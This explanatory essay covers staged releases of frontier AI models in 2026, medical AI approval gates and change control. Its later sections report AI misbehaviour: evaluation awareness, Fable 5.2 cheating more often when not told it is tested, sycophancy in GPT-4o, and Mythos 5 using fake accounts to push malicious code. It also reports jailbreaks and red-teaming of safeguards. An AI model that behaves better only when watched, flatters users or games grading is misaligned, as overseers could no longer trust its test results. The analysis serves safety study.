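By 2026, developers were staging releases mainly by choosing who could use a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited access to partners who defend computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a website that summarises AI news, reports that the programme has over 40 partner organisations. Whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has an advantage, and people who maintain a program can repair its flaws in time if they get the model before attackers do.

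A clinical trial of a new artificial heart is meant to show doctors what later patients can expect. Glasswing, by contrast, would be worthwhile even if Anthropic learned nothing from it, as long as the partners repaired enough software. Anthropic planned no general release, so there was no next stage to set criteria for.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the approach "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026). A few days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began giving a small group of vetted security teams access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its own model that refused fewer security requests.

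A developer that picks its own early users may hear too little about its model's problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets a model early. For the models discussed here, Anthropic and Google picked their own first users, and the US government approved OpenAI's. None of the three releases used such a board.

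### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn within hours

In June Anthropic released two models. It gave Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners and offered Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version, to all users, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Days later, on 12 June, the US government sent the company an order.

The order used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic had done so by the end of the evening.

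The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that Amazon had described a jailbreak to the administration, and that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US and British governments and several private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to watch for successful attacks and shut them down quickly. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

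The plan was sensible, because no testing programme can match the public's persistence. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to break the safeguards, they would put in 10,000 hours, which is comparable to all the testing before launch. But the plan also made Fable's safety depend partly on how well Anthropic could respond after release.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this jailbreak justified a recall. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had read an analysis of Amazon's research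 and also saw no risk beyond what other public models already posed. These are good arguments if the demonstration was all the government had. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders could not check whether there was more.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. It was more powerful and less safe than Fable 5, but a powerful model limited to a few vetted users can be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can try to jailbreak. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Neither Anthropic nor the government published what the company had to show before either model could return. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that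 the company would begin restoring access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days.

This showed that a release can be partly undone. Both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and users reached them over the internet, so the company could cut off hundreds of millions of people in an evening. FDA had no such power over hearts already implanted when it withdrew the Jarvik exemption in 1990. But switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. An attacker who had used Fable to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw.

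The recall was also clumsy. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government had not ordered a general shutdown, but American security teams lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to determine their users' nationality. A clinical hold, by contrast, does not cut off people already in a trial.

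### The executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI earlier that month. It told federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported. Participation was voluntary, and officials would use the time to look for national security risks.

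In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) traces the government's concern to Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it to threaten critical computer networks. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "got everyone really worried", but he conceded that the warning had some truth to it.

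Thirty days may be long enough for a few skilled testers to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended computer, since they can try it directly, but it is a short time in which to notice problems that develop slowly or affect few users. The 30 days are also a maximum wait, whereas the duration thresholds for artificial hearts were minimums. Under the order, a developer could release its model on day 31 whatever the testers had found, unless the government used another power, such as export controls, to stop it.

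The framework was still unfinished when OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 in late June. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the government's request to limit the launch came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

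OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 approved customers, whom it did not name. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the company's earlier tests of Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety rules. The company had also run automated attacks on the safeguards for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, an older Nvidia chip.

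During the preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether they hindered honest customers. A security engineer's request can look much like an attacker's, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker may also block the engineer. Twenty customers who use the model all day could reveal a good deal about this problem.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said that it should not become "the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the security teams who needed them. The point about security teams is the strongest, because 20 customers can include only a tiny fraction of the people who defend computer systems. The harm depends on how long the restriction lasts, though, and OpenAI expected to release the models generally "in the coming weeks".

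Nobody published a criterion for ending the preview, which was a more basic difficulty. OpenAI said it would keep testing and coordinating with its partners, but did not say what result would allow the next stage to begin. Altman had discussed the release with Lutnick two days before the preview began, so to an outsider the decision looked like a negotiation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were deciding who could use a new model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic thought the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent procedure for doing so. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

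When the FDA approves a heart trial in stages, the company running it knows which safety data the agency wants to see next. OpenAI's customers had no such information about when others might get access.

### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first released it outside the company only to members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the members as high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that more than 650 organisations had joined since the programme opened on 3 September. Thousands of Google employees were also already using the model.

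Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process and said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. It planned to widen access after more testing (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), once it was convinced the model was robust enough, but gave no date beyond "soon" (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). The public therefore knew that Google would make the decision, but not what evidence it would be based on.

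The company has written rules that come closer to a gate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against such levels for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control, and covers testing by outsiders. Such an assessment can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how many organisations should use it, or for how long, before it is released to everyone else.

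Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October, after 13 days. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google engineers who used the model submitted over 35 percent more code written by AI agents, and that Google reversed nearly a third fewer changes. The second figure is a useful measure of reliability because a reversed change usually means something went wrong. But both figures come from Google, and engineers may have given the new model different work from the old one. The most widely publicised problem concerned quality. Bloomberg reported that some employees found the model disappointing, which Google denied.

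| Model | First users | Limited stage | Published criterion for widening | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Over 40 organisations | From April | None, as Anthropic planned no general release | Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | From early June, with a two-week break | None for its return | A small group regained access on 26 June |
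| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | None | None for its return | Offline from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved customers | From 26 June | None | OpenAI planned general release within weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Over 650 organisations and Google staff | 13 days | "Robust enough", with no stated measure | General release on 13 October |

Anthropic came a little closer to stating a criterion in November, when it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

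### What trusted users can reveal

Developers chose the early users in these releases because they seemed unlikely to misuse a model, and misuse was the harm that developers and the government feared most. These users are therefore far from a fair sample of all future users. Even if they were a fair sample, and none of Google's 650 organisations misused Argon, the rule of three would only put the true rate of misuse below about one in 200, which would still allow nearly half a million people misusing the model among 100 million users. The first heart patients were sicker than later ones, but their blood clotted in much the same way, whereas a hospital's security team would not use a model as a criminal gang would.

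Fairwind members also used a version of Argon without the safeguards against hacking because their work required it, so their experience could not show whether the public version's safeguards would hold. OpenAI's preview was more informative about safeguards because its customers used GPT-5.6 with them on. Developers still depend on people and programs that imitate attackers to learn how well a model resists real ones, which is closer to testing an artificial heart on a laboratory rig than in its first patients.

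Trusted users are much better at revealing harm that a model does without anyone intending it, such as deleting files or going beyond its instructions, because this can happen to a well-meaning engineer as easily as to anyone. A developer can also intervene in this kind of harm before it has to recall the whole model. Google runs separate monitors that follow Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop the model if it exceeds what the user wanted.

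Developers can also abandon a release before it begins. According to Mills, OpenAI said in September that it was scrapping a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over security issues. Cancelling a release is simpler than recalling a model that customers already depend on.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and weights that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. On 23 October it offered the model as an online service, much as Google had offered Argon ten days earlier. On 4 November it gave up control of the model by publishing the weights, which anyone with enough computing power could then download and run independently.

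Moonshot cannot switch off those copies, even if a government orders it to. It also cannot monitor how people use them or ban a user who attacks a hospital with one. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. Someone running their own copy can also leave out filters that check the model's answers as it writes them, like those OpenAI used for GPT-5.6.

Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, undoing about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent. Someone with the weights might also restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. In 2019 researchers at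 the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

Moonshot's model was available online for 12 days before the weights came out. If a flaw took users 30 days to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery every day, there would be about a two-in-three chance that nobody found it in those 12 days. The chance would be almost the same for Argon's 13 days of limited release, but if users found the flaw a month later, Google could repair the model or take it offline. Moonshot could not do this for weights it had already released, so it needed stronger evidence than Google before releasing them.

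A model's weights may leak even if its developer intends to keep them private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. A leak of Mythos 5 would have made the government's order in June largely useless, because Anthropic could have switched off only its own copies.

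Published weights also limit what other developers achieve by restricting access to their models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models at the start of December. If the lag is the same for hacking ability, security teams with early access to a closed model have roughly three months to fix the vulnerabilities they find with it before attackers can download a similarly capable model.

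## Medical AI that changes after approval

A medical pilot in Utah has a published, measurable test for widening access, which the limited releases of 2026 lacked. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system picks from a short list of creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block or refer anyone who is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

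Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company for up to a year at a time, so officials can learn from the results.

### Three stages of supervision

Nolla's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), sets out how supervision loosens.

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians check |
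|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | Until the pilot ends in October 2027 | One physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports one approving physician and a weekly sample in the last stage, but the state and the company both report two physicians and a monthly sample.

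To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system may not miss a single hard stop. Because the stages have minimum lengths, Nolla can't hurry through one by enrolling patients quickly. Four weeks is long enough to notice irritated skin, but acne creams often take two or three months to work.

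If the physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3 percent. After 500 cases without one, the limit is about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the physicians notice every serious error. If they judge from the same face scans as the AI, the physicians and the AI could all miss something the scans don't show.

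The figures are also valid only if the system stays the same. If Nolla replaced the model after the 400th patient, only the last 100 cases would count as evidence about the new one, and the limit would go back up to 3 percent.

The lack of adverse events in stage 1 is weak evidence about how safe the AI is on its own, because two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. How often they have to do so is more informative. A system with a true agreement rate of 90 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases, so the gate would usually stop it. But a minor disagreement over which cream to use and a missed skin cancer count equally in an agreement rate, so the state needs separate rules for serious harm.

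In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none of them produced a serious error, that would put the serious error rate below 0.03 percent, but only for the version tested.

Errors will be harder to spot in stage 3. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contain a serious error. A random 10 percent sample would miss all five about 59 percent of the time. Nolla would then depend on patients reporting side effects. If it learns of a severe one, it must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. This is a much better way of reversing a stage than surgeons had with artificial hearts.

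### A gate that Utah had to change

Utah's first pilot of this kind, run by the company Doctronic, began with prescription renewals, which carry less risk because a doctor has already chosen the drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI's recommendations generally matched physicians' judgment, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it. The pilot continued, and a working group from the board now discusses new proposals with the state's AI office.

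The original rule let Doctronic's system start sending renewals without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total, subject to the state's approval. The office changed the requirement to 250 in each group of medicines. Under the original rule, if ten groups had supplied 25 prescriptions each, the error rate in any one group could have been as high as 11 percent even with a perfect record. With 250 in a group, that limit falls to about 1.2 percent. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Removing a drug needs no new trial because it only reduces what the system does.

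Nolla's contract with the state also covers changes. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all parties must approve any change to the company's safety protocol in writing, but Nolla must also update its cybersecurity regularly. Treating the two differently is sensible, but some updates belong in both categories. For example, retraining the model to resist patients who try to trick it is a security fix, but it may also change how the model prescribes.

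Utah cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA's permission. FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in the renewals pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But the agency has detailed rules for changes to the medical AI it authorises.

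### Locked and adaptive software

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called software "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. Adaptive software keeps learning as people use it, so the same scan might produce one result in January and another in June.

A locked program suits a design freeze, but its accuracy can still fall if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating patients unlike those in the original tests. Developers also want to retrain locked programs on more data and release the result as a new locked version. Under the traditional approach, they needed a separate authorisation for each significant change, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

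Suppose a company sells a program that helps dermatologists look for cancer in photographs of moles. A change-control plan lets the company agree with FDA in advance on changes to the program. According to FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts.

- The description of changes says what the company intends to alter. It might plan to retrain the program on more photographs of dark skin and to support two new cameras.
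- The test protocol says how the company will develop, check and introduce each change. It might require the new version to find at least 90 percent of cancers in every skin tone, using photographs that played no part in the training.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Better detection on dark skin might come with more false alarms on fair skin, for example, and two changes that are harmless separately might interact.

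FDA reviews the company's plan for future changes as part of the application to sell the device. The company can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as each new version passes its tests. An unlisted change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs a new application. If FDA authorised the program only for dermatologists, a version for patients to use at home would also need one. The company generally cannot rewrite the plan on its own, because it could then lower the pass mark whenever an update failed. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

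FDA had already accepted such a plan for Caption Guidance, which it authorised in February 2020. The program guides a nurse in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists could judge the size of the left ventricle from nearly 99 percent of the scans. FDA's rule for this type of device requires the maker to state how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and to set the measures and pass marks for testing smaller changes in advance.

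This works well for Caption Guidance because the program has one job, and cardiologists can see if an update makes the pictures worse. A frontier model has too many uses for any developer to write a pass mark for each, but a developer could write one for each serious danger, such as helping an attacker break into a computer.

### Trials of a system that keeps learning

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue that medical trials should allow much more change. They say the usual sequence of training a model, freezing it and then testing it suits language models poorly, because these models can learn from doctors' corrections and their results depend on the surrounding software and the people using it. They propose studying the whole system while it continues to learn, with constant monitoring.

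The argument is persuasive in medicine, where treatment guidelines change and a frozen model goes out of date. A two-year trial of a frozen language model might also produce excellent evidence about a version that no one wants to use by the time the trial ends.

Good results from earlier versions can hide a fault in the latest one. Suppose a system treats 950 patients without a serious error and then learns something that gives it a 2 percent rate of serious errors. There is a 36 percent chance that it treats the next 50 patients without one. By the rule of three, 1,000 cases without a serious error would suggest an error rate below 0.3 percent, about a seventh of the true rate.

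Drug researchers also run adaptive trials, in which they may drop a dose or enrol more patients according to rules written beforehand, but the drug itself stays the same. A learning system can change during its trial, so the trial mainly tests whether the developers have a reliable method of updating it. To test the latest version, researchers could keep a frozen copy and randomly assign some patients to it. If the learning version started to do worse than the frozen one, they could switch back.

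### What counts as the same frontier model

A developer gives a frontier model written instructions, tools, safeguards and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. The developer also sets a computing budget, which limits how long the model can work on an answer. Changing any of these can alter what the model does, even if its weights stay the same.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found that memory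 sometimes made the flattery worse.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as might be expected with a model that flatters its users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

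Behaviour can change just as sharply when the weights stay the same. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. Its developer, xAI, blamed a software update that had accidentally restored old instructions, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions were active for 16 hours. A safety test of Grok's weights alone could have given the same result before, during and after the incident.

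The computing budget mainly affects what a model can do. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88 percent when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing power. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities on a small budget may therefore underestimate what its customers can achieve with a large one.

Memory makes FDA's distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms hard to apply. A model with fixed weights is locked in one sense, but if it keeps notes on each user, its answers to the same question will change as the notes grow, and its behaviour can drift for months without an update from the developer. Access to tools can also make a model's mistakes more harmful, because a mistaken attempt to delete a file does no damage until someone gives the model permission to delete files.

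The question of whether two systems are "the same model" therefore has no single answer that is useful for safety. Lawmakers face the same problem when they try to define the product they want to regulate. It is more useful to ask whether a particular test result still applies. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a test of what the model knows about hacking, run without safeguards, applies to both. A test of whether the public can get that knowledge out of Fable provides little evidence about Mythos, which has different safeguards.

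### Which changes need a new test

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that repairs a company's software. The agent has completed 3,000 representative tasks without exceeding its instructions, so it probably exceeds them in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. Ten percent of the completed tasks involved databases. The developer could sort later changes as follows.

| Change | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
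| Renew an expired security certificate on the login page | None | It affects nothing that the agent reads or does |
| Return to the exact version that passed | None, if its surroundings are the same | The old results still apply |
| Replace the database tool | Partial | It should affect only database tasks |
| Block a list of dangerous commands | Partial | The agent may look for another way to do the job |
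| Rewrite the general instructions | Full | They affect every task |
| Retrain the weights | Full | Nobody can tell in advance which tasks will change |
| Let the agent work for ten hours instead of one | Full | Some failures may appear only in long tasks |
| Let it remember earlier tasks | Full, and longer than before | Its notes need time to build up |

In the database tool example, the developer can save work with a partial retest, discarding the 300 old results from database tasks and running 300 new tests. If the agent again stays within its instructions, the developer has 2,700 old results and 300 new ones, with the same mix of tasks as the agent's real work. The limit returns to one in 1,000 with a tenth of the original effort.

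This works only if the new tool doesn't affect the other tasks. The developer can check by also repeating 300 of those, chosen at random. If the change had altered the agent's behaviour in 1 percent or more of the other tasks, the sample would have at least a 95 percent chance of including one of the affected tasks. It could easily miss rarer side effects, so a partial retest always relies on the developer's understanding of the change. The GPT-4o update, whose effects OpenAI had expected to be subtle, shows why that understanding is a poor thing to rely on after retraining.

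Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a developer accepts any version whose task success rate is at most half a percentage point below its predecessor's. After 20 updates, the agent's success rate could be ten points below that of the original version, even though every update passed its comparison. Developers can avoid this by comparing each version with the original or with a fixed standard, as Utah does with its 95 percent rule.

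Retests can raise false alarms too. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Much of the fall came from a formatting change, in which the June version put extra marks around its code that a computer could not run. A person could delete the marks, but a company that fed the answers straight into its own software would have had a real failure, so someone has to look at what changed before deciding how much it matters.

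### What a strict freeze would cost

A strict freeze would require a full restart even for the changes in the table that need only a partial retest or none. Artificial heart engineers could accept this because nobody was trying to break into their pumps during bench tests. People attack a frontier model from its first day online, and some of its flaws become known only because people use it.

A gate might require a system to run for 30 days without a change, while testers find flaws that need fixing at random times, once every ten days on average. The chance of finding none in 30 days is only about 5 percent. If every fix restarted the clock, the system would take about 190 days on average to pass. Most of the delay would come from fixing flaws, so a developer that looked less hard for them would pass sooner.

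The developer could instead postpone the repairs until the 30 days were over. It would then find about three flaws during the test and leave each open for 15 days on average. That might be acceptable if only a few trusted people could use the system. It would be reckless after a general release, when attackers could exploit the same flaws. A strict freeze would have prevented Anthropic from carrying out its plan for Fable 5, which relied on spotting successful jailbreaks and shutting them down quickly.

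A medical pilot could face the same choice. Suppose outsiders found a way to trick Doctronic's system while physicians were still checking its recommendations. Fixing the flaw would change the system being assessed, but leaving it would mean assessing a system that nobody should use.

A freeze blocks good updates, but it also has the large advantage of blocking bad ones. If OpenAI had frozen GPT-4o in early April 2025, its users would never have received the flattering version. The best compromise is probably to freeze the parts that shape behaviour most widely, such as the weights and general instructions, and let developers make narrow repairs under a plan approved in advance.

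Some urgent repairs will still affect every conversation, as OpenAI's new instructions did that Sunday night. Waiting for a full retest would have left the harmful version running. The FDA faced a similar choice after the Phoenix heart, and allowed doctors to act first in an emergency and justify it afterwards. An AI developer could make the repair immediately and reduce exposure until the retest was complete. It could withdraw the model's riskiest permissions or have people approve its actions, as Utah's physicians would after a severe reaction to an acne cream.

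## Models that recognise a test

A retest of a repaired model shows how it will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. An artificial heart such as the Jarvik-7 does, because its pump responds only to physical conditions such as air pressure and blood flow, and not to an engineer's reason for running it.

Machines with software can behave differently when they are tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then. A frontier model can detect a test without anyone writing such a program, because it has read a great deal about AI evaluations in training and can compare its surroundings with what it has read. Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from software tools can reveal a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect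 safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being evaluated. Discussions of it often conflate four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can tell a test from real use | It sorts a mixture of test sessions and real sessions better than chance |
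| It says so | It mentions a test in its answers or written reasoning |
| It behaves differently as a result | Its behaviour changes when researchers alter only its belief about being in a test |
| It does so to reach a goal | The changes keep serving the same aim, such as passing the test, even where that aim calls for different behaviour |

A high rate of suspicion during tests doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real use. If a model suspected a test in 96 of 100 tests and 95 of 100 real sessions, using its suspicions to classify the 200 sessions would give the right answer about half the time. If it suspected a test in only five of the real sessions, the same method would be right more than 95 percent of the time.

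Counting a model's remarks about tests can understate or overstate how often it recognises one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised evaluations but did not always say so. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more such remarks than an earlier model, Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

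The claim about goals is the hardest to establish. A model might have learned in training to be cautious in situations that resemble tests, much as people drive more carefully near a police car without any larger plan. Anthropic looked for hidden goals behind Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as "fairly confident" that the model was trying, by unwanted means, to finish the user's task. That is some reassurance about goals in general, but it doesn't explain why a model might behave better in a test.

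### The findings of late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

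The figure counts every case in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, including any in which it then dismissed the idea. To show that Mythos 5.2 can recognise a test, researchers would also need to know how often it has the same thought during ordinary work.

Anthropic used a more demanding measure in its system card for the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour test, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

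These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the company for not estimating how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a model that recognised a test might behave better, refuse a harmless request or take more risks because it thought nobody could get hurt, and all three could score 6.

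According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's recognition of a test affects Anthropic's confidence in the model's safety. Outsiders have no estimate of the size or direction of this effect, so they can't tell how to adjust their own confidence.

The company and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested after a security incident in July 2026. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree over whether newer models did better because of training or because the models recognised the evaluation.

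OpenAI has the same difficulty. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect. Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. If its next model does better in the tests, the company will still need to measure separately how much recognising a test affects the results before it can say how much of the improvement will carry over to real use.

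In the worst case, recognition could make most of a test worthless. The software-repair agent's 3,000 clean tasks put its rate of exceeding instructions below 0.1 percent. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of those tasks and always behaved well when it did, only 120 tasks would count as evidence, and the true rate could be as high as 2.5 percent. If recognition affected 43 percent of the tasks, 1,710 would still count, and the upper limit on the rate would be about 0.18 percent. If recognition made no difference, all 3,000 would count.

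### When recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, just as many people work the same way whether or not a supervisor is watching. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for this consistency, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance". If a model had it, developers could rely on their tests even if the model recognised every one.

There is some evidence that models have behaved this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which a task tempted models to take an improper shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it, so being told about the test made little difference.

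Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. It seemed to peralice to be the first model whose cheating depended on whether it had been told about a test. If that is right, the reply was roughly true of the earlier model but false of Fable 5.2, so a developer who shows that one version behaves consistently can't assume that later versions will too.

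The result needs repeating. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the added line because it had the strongest effect in earlier experiments, so the result may exaggerate the usual effect. The post also calls the findings "very tentative", but its other observations support them. Across a broader set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. It still cheated on a programming task whose exploitable flaws were accidental. In peralice's view, Fable 5.2 probably lies, overclaims and exploits weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

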